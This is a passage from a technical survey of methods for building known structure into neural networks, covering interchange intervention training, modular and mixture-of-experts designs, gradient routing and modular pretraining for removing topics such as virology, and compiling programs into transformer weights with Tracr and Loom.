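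Without typed swaps, the top-right quarter can receive only digits that already appear there in the training grids. The resulting network matched the causal model on 99.47% of swaps in training but only 16.88% in the test, and it got almost every test answer wrong. Enforcing the right structure on familiar inputs was not enough to produce it on unfamiliar ones, and attempts to fix a system's goals in this way could fail for the same reason.

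Data augmentation supplies the same missing combinations using pixels instead of activations, and it came within about three percentage points of interchange training. Interchange training copies activations so early in the network that it is similar to pasting in a piece of the image. Most of the improvement on this task therefore seems to come from supplying the missing combinations, and a smaller part from the causal structure itself.

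### Commands and sentence pairs

The gains were smaller on ReaSCAN, where the network must produce the sequence of actions that carries out a command given to an agent on a grid. The causal model reads the target's size, colour and shape from the command, finds the target on the grid, computes its horizontal and vertical distances from the agent, and lists the actions. The alignment map divided 75 activations for the command equally, with 25 each for size, colour and shape. It divided another 100, from which the network starts to produce actions, into 50 for each distance.

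There were four tests. In the colour test, the network had seen yellow circles and red squares in training but never a command about a yellow square. In the size test, it had never seen a command about a small cylinder. In the direction test, the target lay south-west of the agent, which never happened in training. In the length test, the task took 11 to 13 actions, while training tasks took at most 10. Each score is the share of tasks in which the network got the whole sequence of actions right, averaged over three training runs.

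| Training | Colour | Size | Direction | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 55.98% | 41.67% | 0.00% | 5.72% |
| Multi-task | 76.91% | 39.46% | 0.00% | 9.05% |
| Interchange | 74.12% | 65.65% | 0.26% | 10.20% |
| Interchange and multi-task | 80.37% | 74.84% | 14.72% | 25.82% |

Sizes were the only test on which interchange training alone clearly beat multi-task training. On colours, the two differed by less than the variation between runs. Combining them gave the best score on every test, but scores for direction and length remained poor.

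The causal model solves all four tests perfectly, so a network that followed it everywhere would too. On the direction and length tests, even the best network matched it on only 11.79% and 8.49% of swaps, so it was not following the causal model there. The method also leaves the designer to choose the alignment map and how to pair bases with sources. Geiger and colleagues report that both choices affected performance, the alignment map substantially.

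MQNLI is a language task in which the network classifies whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. For this task, Geiger and colleagues started from BERT, a 12-layer language model already trained on large amounts of text. Their causal model has one intermediate variable, the relation between the verb phrases of the two sentences. For example, "happily eats some stale bread" entails "eats some bread". The causal model combines this relation with the rest of each sentence to get the answer.

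Earlier work found that BERT, trained in the usual way, reached about 90% accuracy on the task and only partly represented these relations. Interchange training raised both its accuracy and its share of matched swaps to nearly 100%, as long as the alignment map placed the variable in layer 6 or later. Accuracy was lower when the variable was in the first few layers, perhaps because those layers have not yet combined enough information from the two sentences.

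Data augmentation also produced perfect answers on MQNLI. This time it pasted the verb phrase of one example into another, so that the training data covered what had been missing. But the resulting network matched the causal model on few of the swaps. It lacked the intended structure, at least in the activations specified in the alignment map. Swaps test only those activations, so the network could still have computed the same relation elsewhere.

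This result supports the method better than the digit task does, because extra data led to the right answers but not to intermediate values that people can locate and change with predictable effects.

### Activations assigned to no variable

An alignment map can leave many activations unassigned, and interchange intervention training never swaps them. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) showed in *INTERPBENCH* that these unassigned activations can still affect the output even when the assigned ones pass every test.

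Their example is a network with three activations that should compute 3x + 2, where only one of the three belongs to the target algorithm. The following values show how this can go wrong:

h₁ = 3x + 2,  h₂ = x,  h₃ = −x
y = h₁ + h₂ + h₃

The alignment map covers only h₁. For x = 1, the output is 5 + 1 − 1 = 5, which is correct. Copying h₁ from a source with x = 4 gives 14 + 1 − 1 = 14, which is also correct because 3 · 4 + 2 = 14. The network therefore has perfect accuracy on ordinary inputs and on swaps of h₁. But copying only h₂ from the same source gives 5 + 4 − 1 = 8, because the unassigned activations affect the output and had only been cancelling each other.

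Strict interchange intervention training, the remedy that Gupta and colleagues propose, adds a loss for swaps that should have no effect:

L_strict = Σ Loss( y_b, N(b; U ← U(s)) )

U is an unassigned part of the network, and y_b is the right answer for the base input. In the example, swapping h₂ should leave the output at 5, so the output of 8 counts as an error. For each pair of inputs, training makes one correction for swapping an assigned part, one for swapping an unassigned part, and one for the ordinary run on the base input.

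Gupta and colleagues used this method to build InterpBench, a set of 86 small transformers for testing interpretability tools. These tools are used to find which parts of a network carry out a task, and their findings are hard to check unless the correct answer is already known. For 85 of the networks, the target algorithm comes from a program that the compiler Tracr had turned into a transformer. The compiled transformers are not realistic test cases themselves because most of their weights are zero. The last network performs indirect object identification, completing a sentence such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to" with the right name.

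For the main evaluation, Gupta and colleagues used 16 of the program-based networks and the one for indirect objects, each trained until it passed every sampled swap, whether the swapped part was assigned or unassigned. In a further test, no unassigned part changed the answer on more than 9% of swaps, and most never did. In networks trained without the strict loss, several unassigned parts had a strong influence.

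The strict loss allows an unassigned part to make a constant contribution. If a part always adds 7 to the output, replacing its 7 with another 7 changes nothing, but setting the part to zero removes the 7. When Gupta and colleagues set unassigned parts to zero, some networks made errors, and in one of them the typical unassigned part changed the answer on 75% of inputs. They note that these networks might not follow their algorithms entirely, but also that many researchers distrust zeroing because it can put a network in a state it never normally reaches. Replacing each part's activations with their average instead had almost no effect.

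A more serious limit is that the swaps use only inputs from the training distribution. An unassigned part that stays constant on all of those inputs may vary on an unusual one, and the loss does not prevent it from affecting the answer then. The parenthesis networks that reverted to a shortcut on unfamiliar strings may have had such a part.

Strict training can also fail. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) describes an attempt to add networks for 30 more programs. One program did not compile in time, and 21 of the trained networks failed to reproduce their program's behaviour on new inputs, leaving eight networks. The weight on the strict loss also needs tuning. When Gupta and colleagues set it too low, unassigned parts kept their influence, and when they set it too high, the assigned parts matched fewer swaps. Most of their networks took 1 to 8 hours to train on a single graphics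 processor. For the benchmark *MIB* (2025), researchers trained a new six-layer network to identify indirect objects, and the final run took 70 hours on a faster processor.

### Later uses and the size of the networks

Researchers have since applied interchange training to several practical problems. Language models usually read text in chunks of several letters, so they do not see how words are spelled. *Inducing Character-level Structure in Subword-based Language Models* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used typed swaps to give such models internal variables for individual characters, and tested them on tasks such as reversing a word, unscrambling it or correcting its spelling. Another project from 2022 applied the method to distillation, in which a small network learns to imitate a larger one. The larger network, a version of BERT, replaced the causal model. The small network became better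 at predicting missing words and at standard language tests, according to a summary in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (Esponera and Cinà, 2025).

Esponera and Cinà's own study is about type 1 diabetes. Their causal model uses 13 equations to describe the flow of glucose and insulin through the body. It came from a simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts as a substitute for some preclinical trials. They built a network of 13 modules, connected in the same pattern as the equations, and assigned one variable to each module. The network predicted blood glucose at 30, 45, 60 and 120 minutes after breakfast. They trained it on data from 160 simulated patients and tested it on 30 others.

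The simulator contains feedback loops, which did not fit a network that goes directly from breakfast to the prediction. After Esponera and Cinà removed the loops, interchange training gave lower average errors than standard training at all four times, but the ranges of the results overlapped and the sample was too small for a test of statistical significance. With the original simulator, none of the four network designs they tried improved on every measure at every time. Published models that use other methods were mostly more accurate, although their tests were different and sometimes easier.

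Regardless of its effect on accuracy, giving each variable its own loss let Esponera and Cinà see which parts of the causal model the network matched least well. These were the equations for glucose in the blood, in the tissues and under the skin. They also warn that the method does not protect against a mistaken causal model. If an equation is wrong, training pushes the network to follow it.

By late 2026, published work had applied interchange training to networks with up to a few hundred million trained parameters, far fewer than the leading language models have. The version of BERT that Geiger and colleagues used has about 110 million. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses strict training to produce many different networks that follow the same program. Some are as wide as a mid-sized language model, with 2,048 activations per position, but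 they have only two to six layers and perform simple tasks.

The largest case is *CAuSE* (Bandyopadhyay, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2025), which trained about 450 million parameters. Its system writes explanations for the decisions of a classifier that takes in images and text. The system contains a copy of the classifier's final layers, and swaps train this copy to respond as the original does. The size is somewhat misleading, because the swaps take place only in the final layers and the target is another network, not an algorithm that a person wrote. The full method scored best in 10 of 12 comparisons on whether the explainer's answers changed along with the classifier's. But it also pulled the copy's weights towards those of the original, so the swaps may not account for the whole result.

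For larger models, supplying a causal model is a bigger obstacle to interchange training than software is. The library *pyvene* (2024) supports interchange training and demonstrates it on GPT-2 in a few lines of code. A researcher still has to supply the causal model, as *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) points out. People can write one for following a pointer or comparing two verb phrases, but nobody has one for everything a general language model does.

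With larger models, researchers more often use swaps to look for variables that ordinary training has already produced. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) does this in a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, where about 90% of swaps had the predicted effect. The variables did not always carry over to a new format. When multiple-choice options were labeled with digits, swaps from other questions worked less than half the time, although the model answered 95% of these digit-labeled questions correctly.

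Training on altered activations does not always require a full causal model. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) trains language models to report the values of their own activations. A model could learn to predict these values from the input text without using the activation itself. To prevent this, the training replaces the activation with a random number and uses that number as the correct answer. The text contains no clue to the random number, so the model can report it only by using the activation. Models trained this way also gave better reports on unfamiliar kinds of input.

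## Dividing a network into parts with set jobs

Interchange intervention training needs a causal model with variables that a person has written down. A looser approach is to specify only which part of the network does which job, and let training determine how each part does it. Designers can enforce this division by leaving out connections so that some parts cannot exchange information. They can also control which training examples can change each part's weights.

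### Modules assembled from a question

In *Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks*, Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues (2015) built networks that answer questions about pictures. For each question, a grammar parser picks small networks, called modules, from a fixed kit and connects them in an order that follows the sentence. Most modules pass each other an attention map, a grid of numbers that are high where the picture contains something of interest. The network for "Is there a red shape above a circle?" has four steps.

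1. `attend[red]` and `attend[circle]` each take the picture and produce a map, one of the red shapes and one of the circles.
2. `re-attend[above]` takes the map of circles and moves the marks upwards.
3. `combine[and]` takes both maps and keeps the places marked on each.
4. `measure[is]` takes the resulting map and answers "yes" if any marks remain.

The layout determines what each module can receive. `measure[is]` has no connection to the picture, so any information about colour must reach it through the map, whatever the input or weights. (Weight-sparse transformers apply the same idea to individual weights by keeping most of them at zero.) But the map's numbers are unrestricted, so they could carry unintended information, as the leaking concept values did.

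A module's name does not guarantee what the module does. All the modules train together on questions, pictures and final answers, and no training signal specifically teaches `attend[red]` to find red. Andreas and colleagues call the names "a notational convenience". In the example, `attend[circle]` could move the marks upwards itself and `re-attend[above]` could leave them where they are, and the answer would be the same. Reusing modules discourages this, because the same `attend[circle]` is also used in questions about circles below squares, where misplaced marks cause errors. Whether a module does the job in its name therefore depends on the mix of training questions.

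On a set of 244 yes-or-no questions about coloured shapes, the assembled networks answered 90.6% correctly, compared with 65.3% for a conventional network and 63.0% for always giving the more common answer. Assembled networks trained without any of the longest questions, which need six modules, still answered 89.7% of those correctly. The maps that Andreas and colleagues inspected also matched the modules' names.

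Photographs were harder, and the modules alone scored 42.7% on them. The full system scored 54.8% because it averaged the modules' answer with that of a second network, which predicts an answer from the wording of the question. The second network can predict that a bear is brown without any module finding the bear, so the full system's answer no longer had to come from the steps in the layout.

The layout can also be wrong. *Inferring and Executing Programs for Visual Reasoning* (2017) reports that the parser often failed on longer questions and fell back on a default layout that ignored the question's structure. *Learning to Reason* (2017) describes a system that learns to choose the layout. This avoids the parser's mistakes, but the designer no longer fixes how the layout is chosen.

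### Modules that compete for the input

Goyal, Lamb and colleagues (2019), in *Recurrent Independent Mechanisms*, restricted communication without giving any module a job. A recurrent network reads a sequence one step at a time and carries a list of activations forward. They split this list into modules, typically six. At each step, every module compares the current input with a blank one to score the input's relevance to that module. The highest-scoring modules, for example four of the six, update their activations, and the others keep theirs unchanged. The active modules can then read from all the others.

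In one test, a network had to read a short string of characters, wait through a run of blanks, and reproduce the string. After training with 50 blanks, the modular network had an error of 0.00 when tested with 200, while LSTMs (a standard type of recurrent network) of two sizes had errors of 3.56 and 4.32. A different set of modules was active during the wait, which fits the idea that idle modules preserved the string.

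The gains were less consistent on handwritten digits read pixel by pixel. Goyal and colleagues trained on images 14 pixels wide and tested on images 19 pixels wide. With four of six modules active, the network classified 73.4% correctly, against 52.2% for the better LSTM. It scored 43.1% with five active and 56.2% with all six. The design guarantees that an inactive module keeps its contents for that step, but it doesn't determine what any module specialises in, and a higher score doesn't show what that is.

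### Whether modules specialise without instruction

Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, tested specialisation on tasks for which they knew the right division. In the simplest, each example has two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and a label c that selects one of R rules:

y = α_c · x₁ + β_c · x₂

Each rule has its own constants α and β. The network has as many modules as rules, and its output is a weighted sum of the modules' outputs, with weights p₁ to p_R that add up to 1. Ideally, each rule would have a module to itself. Mittal and colleagues compared four designs.

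| Design | What sets the weights p |
|---|---|
| Monolithic | Nothing, since there is only one large module |
| Modular | Each module's own confidence, based on the numbers and the label |
| Modular, label only | A learned function of the label |
| Assigned | The designer, who gives each rule its own module |

They trained about 20,000 networks in all, varying the number of rules from 2 to 32, the network size, the module type and the task type.

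To measure the result, they computed how much the choice of module reveals about the rule. With equally common rules, the score is

S = 1 − I(module; rule) / log R

where I is the mutual information, the amount that one quantity tells about the other. Suppose that there are four rules. Modules 1 and 2 handle one rule each, module 4 handles two, and module 3 is never active. The mutual information is 1.5 bits and log R is 2 bits, so S is 0.25. A perfect division scores 0. If all four modules contribute equally to every rule, S is 1. A second measure, collapse, is one minus R times the share of the least-used module. It is 1 in the first case because module 3 is idle, and 0 when all modules contribute equally. Using every module evenly is therefore no sign that they have separate jobs.

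The assigned design performed best in most comparisons, and its advantage grew with the number of rules. Modular networks that learned their own division usually outperformed monolithic ones, though often only slightly, and with few rules the monolithic networks did about as well or better. The learned divisions were better than random ones but far from perfect, and both specialisation and collapse got worse as the number of rules rose. Basing the weights on the label alone helped only slightly.

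Mittal and colleagues prove that, given enough capacity, the other three designs can compute anything the assigned design can. All of these networks could therefore have represented the perfect division, but training by gradient descent didn't produce it. The experiments used generic training settings and very simple rules, so better tuning might narrow the gap. Even so, a designer who wants a particular division has good reason to impose it.

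### Experts in large language models

Many large language models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a learned router sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to a few of them. Despite the name, ordinary training doesn't seem to produce one expert for biology and another for code. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) finds much narrower roles, such as completing rare chemical terms. *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) describes a "standing committee" of experts that handle words such as "What" and "Suppose" whatever the subject, while technical terms are spread across many other experts.

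A stricter test is to disable experts and see which abilities get worse. Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026), in *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, did this with Command A+, a model with 218 billion parameters. They used the router's choices to pick 16 experts for each of six subjects, and recorded their predictions before disabling any experts. A group counted as a module if disabling it harmed performance on its own subject more than disabling 16 random experts did, and harmed performance on every other subject at most a third as much as on its own.

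Only the Arabic group clearly passed. Disabling it raised the loss on Arabic text by 1.80, well above the upper range of 0.64 for random groups, and the largest side effect was an increase of 0.43 on English. Disabling the mathematics group lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on mathematics and 11 on general reasoning, but these tests had only 25 and 80 questions respectively. Salomone and colleagues studied only one model, so the finding that one group in six passed may not hold for other models.

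Developers can instead build the division into training. *EMO* (2026) points out that sending each subject to its own experts requires subject labels for all the training text, which are hard to obtain and often ambiguous. Its alternative makes all the tokens in a document share one pool of experts, so that groups of experts form around the kinds of document in the data. These groups work in isolation, but the designer does not choose their subjects.

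*FlexOlmo* (2025) divides the network by training data rather than by which parts can communicate, and assigns each expert a dataset. Data owners train their experts separately, and the developer combines them afterwards without any joint training. Adding these experts to one trained on public data improved results by 41% on average. If an owner later withdraws, the developer can leave out their expert. This also removes what the model learned from that owner's data, because no other expert trained on it.

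### Masking gradients

Gradient routing brings this second kind of division inside a single network that trains on everything at once. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, leave the forward computation alone and change only the backward pass of gradient descent. Ordinarily, the slope of the loss at an activation v is a sum over the later values u that depend directly on v. Gradient routing multiplies each term by a mask α:

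slope(v) = Σ α · slope(u) · ∂u/∂v

The designer sets α separately for each training example and each connection. A value of 1 gives ordinary training and a value of 0 blocks the update. In code, it takes a few lines:

```
for layer, m in zip(layers, masks):
    a = layer(x)
    x = m * a + (1 - m) * stop(a)
```

`stop(a)` has the same value as `a`, but the backward pass treats it as a constant. The layer therefore outputs `a` whatever the mask `m` is, and the gradient is multiplied by `m` before it reaches the layer's weights.

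A network with two regions shows the effect. Its output is y = h₁ + h₂, where

h₁ = u₁x₁ + u₂x₂  and  h₂ = v₁x₁ + v₂x₂

Type A examples have input (1, 0) and answer 2, and type B examples have input (0, 1) and answer 3. The designer routes A to region 1 and B to region 2, and all weights start at zero. On the first B example the output is 0, so the slope of the squared loss is −6 for both u₂ in region 1 and v₂ in region 2. An ordinary step of one tenth of the slope raises both weights to 0.6. Routing sets the mask on region 1 to 0, so only v₂ rises. The table gives the final weights and the answers after someone deletes region 2.

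| Training | u₁, u₂ | v₁, v₂ | Answer to A | Answer to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1, 1.5 | 1, 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Routed | 2, 0 | 0, 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Routed, half of B unlabelled | 2, 1 | 0, 2 | 2 | 1 |

Ordinary training spreads both skills over both regions, so the deletion damages both skills. Routing confines each skill to its own region. In the last row, half of the B examples are unlabelled. They are mixed in with the labelled ones and update both regions, so region 1 learns a third of the B skill. Filtering, the usual alternative, would discard the labelled B examples and train on the rest, and the network would learn the full answer of 3 from the unlabelled B examples.

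The leak disappears if the labelled examples come first. In that case, v₂ reaches 3 before any unlabelled example appears, so the error is already zero and region 1 learns nothing about B. Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption. Once a region has the features for some job, it also handles related unlabelled examples, which leaves less error for other regions to learn from.

### Splitting representations and removing capabilities

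Cloud and colleagues first applied the method to a network that compresses images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and reconstructs them. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to the first 16 numbers and 5 to 9 to the last 16, and added a penalty that keeps the numbers small. To check the split, they trained a separate decoder on only the last 16 numbers. It reconstructed 5 to 9 but produced nearly the same blur for every digit from 0 to 4. This separation doesn't happen by itself, since a network trained on only five of the digits can reconstruct the other five fairly well.

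Researchers routed the word "California" to a single activation in 13 of the 20 layers of a language model with 303 million parameters. "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" also became associated with that activation without being routed to it. Raising the activation made the model write about California.

To remove a capability, the designer adds spare neurons, routes the unwanted data to them during training, and deletes them at the end. Cloud and colleagues tried this on children's stories, treating any that mentioned forests or trees as unwanted. Filtering was the most robust method when every such story had a label. When some labels were missing, routing removed more, at some cost to the other stories. (They also used routing in a reinforcement learner, to separate two behaviours.)

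A larger test used a model with 0.7 billion parameters and routed 20 words related to virology. Deleting the region raised the loss by about 1.7 on virology text and about 1.9 on general text. The removal became selective only after a little further training on general text and on two virology documents, which were included to see whether the knowledge would come back. The increases were then 0.182 for virology and 0.032 for general text.

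Such damage can arise if the example is changed so that B has the input (1, 1), which overlaps with A. Training on B now changes v₁ as well as v₂, and region 2 starts to supply part of the answer to A. Training ends with u₁, v₁ and v₂ all at 1, and deleting region 2 cuts the answer to A from 2 to 1.

### Selective gradient masking and missing labels

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) addressed this problem with selective gradient masking. The method reserves a small part of every layer for the target subject and treats each of three kinds of training example differently.

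| Example | Forward pass | Weights updated |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as target | Whole network | Reserved part only |
| Labelled as general | Reserved part set to zero | General part only |
| Unlabelled | Whole network | All |

Training A with region 2 set to zero, as in the second row, fixes the problem in the example. u₁ then has to reach 2 by itself, so deleting region 2 no longer harms A. But the deletion lowers the answer to B only from 3 to 2, because B can still use what region 1 learned from A. The mask guarantees that labelled target examples don't update the general weights, but general knowledge can still help with the target subject.

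The new method also applies the mask later. It computes all gradients normally, then discards the updates to the general weights. The original method blocked gradients at the activations, which distorted the updates to the weights that should learn. It also let target data change some general weights, including those that carry results out of the reserved part.

Shilov and colleagues measured leakage in a 64-million-parameter model trained on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the target. When 20% of the Spanish text had no label, the model trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After deletion, it was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, a leakage of 0.7%. Filtering has a leakage of 100% by definition, since the model learns normally from everything the filter misses. Leakage fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters.

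A second experiment used imperfect labels from an automatic classifier to remove knowledge of biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. The table shows compute penalties. A penalty of 5% means an ordinary model could reach the same loss with 5% less computation.

| Method | Medicine, chemistry, environment | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Filter out biology | 7% | −10% |
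| Filter out biology and related subjects | 67% | −15% |
| Selective masking | 38% | 5% |

Shilov and colleagues also give the last figure as 6%. The filtered models have negative penalties because they used the saved computation to train on more general text. On biology, masking set the model back by 99% and the filters by about 95%. Relearning biology took 350 training steps after either masking or the stricter filter, but only 50 after a method that suppresses knowledge once training is finished.

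Full masking is a drawback for anyone who wants to keep the model's knowledge of biology. Before deletion, the fully masked model had learned biology so slowly that its penalty was 85%. Letting biology text update some shared weights reduced the penalty but made the separation less strict.

### Several removable modules in one model

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) made that compromise adjustable. Its method, GRAM, adds a small module for each restricted subject to every layer of a transformer. Text on virology, for example, always updates the virology module, and it updates the general weights with a probability that the designer chooses. In the main experiment, on a model with 800 million parameters, this probability was one half. The general weights therefore learned directly from some of the restricted text, and the evidence that they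 retained little of it comes from tests rather than from the design.

The four subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Switching each module on or off gives 16 versions of the model from one training run. Roland and colleagues compared five of these versions with five models trained on filtered data, which together took five times as much training. The two groups performed similarly on both the kept and the removed subjects, and brief retraining on the removed subjects restored about equally little performance in both.

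When only half of the training data had labels, GRAM did better than filtering. Roland and colleagues express a model's loss as the share of an ordinary training run needed to reach it. On removed subjects, this was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for filtering. The 0.60 partly reflects general command of the language, which accounts for much of the reduction in loss on any text. Across seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the gap between removed and retained subjects widened with size. However, the models with 2 and 5 billion parameters had only one run each, and the largest did suspiciously well on virology with the module on, which Roland and colleagues attribute to its training settings.

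A simpler method did about as well as GRAM when all the labels were right. It trains a general model without the restricted text, freezes it, and then trains a small add-on for each subject. This gives a firmer guarantee than GRAM because the general weights are never trained on text labelled as restricted. But GRAM tolerated missing labels better, and its modules worked better together than the add-ons, which interfered with each other when several were active.

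Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, which describes the same research, says the company has not applied GRAM to any Claude model. Roland and colleagues don't know whether the separation would survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. They also measured only how well the models predict text, which is an indirect measure of what someone could do with them.

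## Compiling programs into network weights

Gradient routing and GRAM control which part of a network learns something, but training still determines the algorithm that part carries out. A compiler instead calculates every weight from a program, without any training. If the compiler is correct, the designer knows the network's algorithm as a programmer knows an application's source code.

### Turning a short program into layers

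A transformer keeps a list of activations for each position in its input. Each layer reads from these lists and adds its results to them in two steps. The attention step moves information between positions. Each of its heads scores every pair of positions, turns each position's scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses them to give that position a weighted average of values from the positions it reads. The feed-forward step works on one position at a time. Its units compute weighted sums and replace negative results with zero, an operation written as relu(a) = max(0, a).

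In 2021, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav designed RASP, a programming language whose instructions correspond to these two steps. *Tracr-Injection* (Vergara-Browne and Soto, 2025) describes RASP's main purpose as showing which algorithms a transformer can carry out in theory. In 2023, Lindner and colleagues introduced Tracr, a compiler that turns RASP programs into working weights.

The program below reads a string of parentheses and computes, at each position, what share of the symbols so far are opening ones.

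```
is_open = (tokens == "(")
so_far  = select(indices, indices, <=)
share   = aggregate(so_far, is_open)
```

`select` states which positions each position reads from, in this case itself and all earlier ones. `aggregate` averages the values it finds there. For strings of up to four symbols, compilation takes four steps. (This is slightly simplified, since Tracr also adds a marker at the start of the input.)

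1. The compiler reserves eight activations at every position: two for the token, four for the position, one for `is_open` and one for `share`. An opening parenthesis in third place starts with 1, 0 for its token, 0, 0, 1, 0 for its position, and zeros for the two results.
2. `is_open` becomes one feed-forward unit in layer 1. It has a weight of 1 from the activation for "(" and a weight of 0 from all the others.
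3. `select` becomes the scores of an attention head in layer 2. When position i reads from position j, the score is 100 if j ≤ i and 0 otherwise.
4. `aggregate` tells the same head to average `is_open` and to put the result in `share`.

Attention weights are proportional to the exponentials of the scores. In third place, each of the first three positions therefore gets a weight of e¹⁰⁰ / (3e¹⁰⁰ + 1), which equals one third to more than 40 decimal places. The string `())(` gives these values:

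| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | ( | ) | ) | ( |
| `is_open`, after layer 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| `share`, after layer 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The nesting rule from the parenthesis experiment needs only a little more. A string obeys it if the share never drops below one half and ends at exactly one half. The feed-forward step of layer 2 is still free, and two units there can flag a violation:

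flag = relu(3 − 6 · share) − relu(2 − 6 · share)

The flag is 1 for a share of 1/3 and 0 for a share of 1/2 or more. A third layer averages the flags over the whole string and accepts only if the average is 0 and the final share is 1/2. On `())(` the average is 1/4, so the network rejects it. Some of the 270 trained parenthesis networks learned the counting rule and others learned a shortcut, but these weights implement only the nesting rule.

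The compiler also determines the alignment map, because it gives each variable its own activations. An experimenter who wants to change `share` at the third position knows which activation to set and can calculate the effect. This makes compiled networks useful for testing interpretability tools, which was Tracr's original purpose. InterpBench later took most of its target algorithms from Tracr programs.

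### Loops and readable networks

A RASP program has a fixed number of instructions, so it compiles into a fixed number of layers, but some algorithms need more steps for larger inputs. Breadth-first search, for example, took three steps on the five-node graph described earlier and would take more on a longer chain. *ALTA* (2025) presents a language that adds loops to RASP, with a compiler whose networks apply the same layer repeatedly. It also includes an interpreter that runs programs symbolically without building a network. When a trained transformer fails at a task, the cause may be its training or a limit of the design, and a compiled program that solves the task shows that the design is capable of it.

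In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) worked in the opposite direction, training a transformer under constraints that let people convert the trained model into a readable program. For instance, each attention head reads named variables with a limited set of values and stores its result as a new variable. The designer fixes the program's form, while training determines the algorithm. These constraints make the algorithm easier to inspect, but anyone who wants a particular one has to read the program to check whether training produced it.

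### Computers inside a transformer

Tracr has to produce new weights for every program. In *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* (2023), Giannou, Rajput and colleagues instead compiled a computer into the weights once. Their transformer runs in a loop and reads both the program and its memory from the input. The computer has a single instruction, which subtracts one number from another and jumps to a different place in the program if the result is zero or less. This instruction is enough to express any computation, but programs become long, and executing each one of their instructions takes ten layers.

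Turkcan (2026), in *Loom*, extends the design to 22 instructions in eight layers. A compiler translates a subset of the programming language C into these instructions. One pass through the layers carries out one instruction:

| Layer | Job |
|---|---|
| 1 | Fetch the instruction at the current place in the program |
| 2 | Read its inputs from memory and prepare them |
| 3 | Follow addresses that are themselves stored in memory |
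| 4 | Subtract |
| 5 | Write the result to memory |
| 6 and 7 | Find the next instruction |
| 8 | Correct small rounding errors |

Only layer 4 does arithmetic on the data, because layer 2 prepares the inputs of all 22 instructions so that a subtraction gives the right result. To find the bit of a − b worth P, layer 4 ignores all higher bits of both numbers and subtracts what remains of b from what remains of a. The bit is 1 if this difference is between −P and −1 or is at least P, and 0 otherwise.

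In binary, 6 − 3 is 110 − 011. For the answer's bit worth 2, the last two bits of 6 are worth 2 and the last two bits of 3 are worth 3, so D is −1 and the bit is 1. The same rule gives 1 for the bit worth 1 and 0 for the bit worth 4, so the answer is 011, or 3. Each comparison takes two feed-forward units, much like the flag for the nesting rule. For example, relu(D + P + 1) − relu(D + P) is 1 if D is at least −P and 0 otherwise.

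Turkcan proved this rule correct for numbers of any length and checked it on all 65,536 pairs of 8-bit numbers. The standard version of Loom has 4.7 million parameters and room for 928 instructions. Its programs include a Snake game that takes 210 instructions and a Sudoku solver that takes 284.

*Can LLMs Be Computers?* (Tzamos, 2026) describes a similar machine from the company Percepta. It turns C code into tokens, which a transformer executes reliably for millions of steps in seconds. Turkcan reports that the transformer has seven layers and only 36 activations per position. Loom's memory has a fixed size, whereas Percepta's machine adds to a record at every step.

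A growing record is normally slow to search, because an attention head compares the current position with every earlier one. *Yes, LLMs Can Be Computers. Now What?*, a post by austegard.com, explains how Percepta avoids this by placing memory addresses on a parabola. Suppose that address j has the key (2j, −j²) and that a request for address i is the pair (i, 1). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding gives the score

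2ij − j² = i² − (i − j)²

The score is highest when the stored address j equals the requested address i. For example, a request for address 3 scores 8 at address 2, 9 at address 3 and 8 at address 4. Since the keys lie on a curve that always bends the same way, each comparison can rule out about half of the remaining addresses, so searching a million entries takes about 20 comparisons.

The weights of an interpreter of this kind determine how a program runs, but the program itself comes from the input, so replacing the Sudoku solver with Snake changes none of the weights. A designer who wants the network to follow a particular algorithm must therefore also control the part of the input that contains the program.

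### Language models that write weights

Tracr and Loom's compiler follow fixed translation rules. In November 2026, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues reported in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* that a general-purpose language model can write working weights itself. They asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for networks that play three miniature Atari games. Astra had the rules and source code of each game but could not run code, and it wrote all the weights in one reply. The Breakout network has 20,486 weights.

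In *Weight-Space Programming*, Maier (2026) reports the scores, each averaged over 1,000 games, and compares them with those of networks that Takehi and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning for 500 million steps.

| Game | Written by Astra | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 517.4 | 25.3 |
| Asterix | 53.2 | 55.2 |
| Seaquest | 53.1 | 88.9 |

Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute repeated the experiment within days. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) report in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* that Astra's Breakout networks scored 514, 550 and 307 in three runs. They consider the trained networks a weak comparison because a published training run reached about 679 on Breakout, although that run may have counted points differently.

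To test whether Astra was reproducing a network from its training data, Goworek and colleagues made two new versions of Breakout, one with left and right swapped and one upside down. Networks that Astra wrote for these versions scored 515 on average, while its network for the standard game scored almost nothing on them. Astra must therefore have worked from the game's code.

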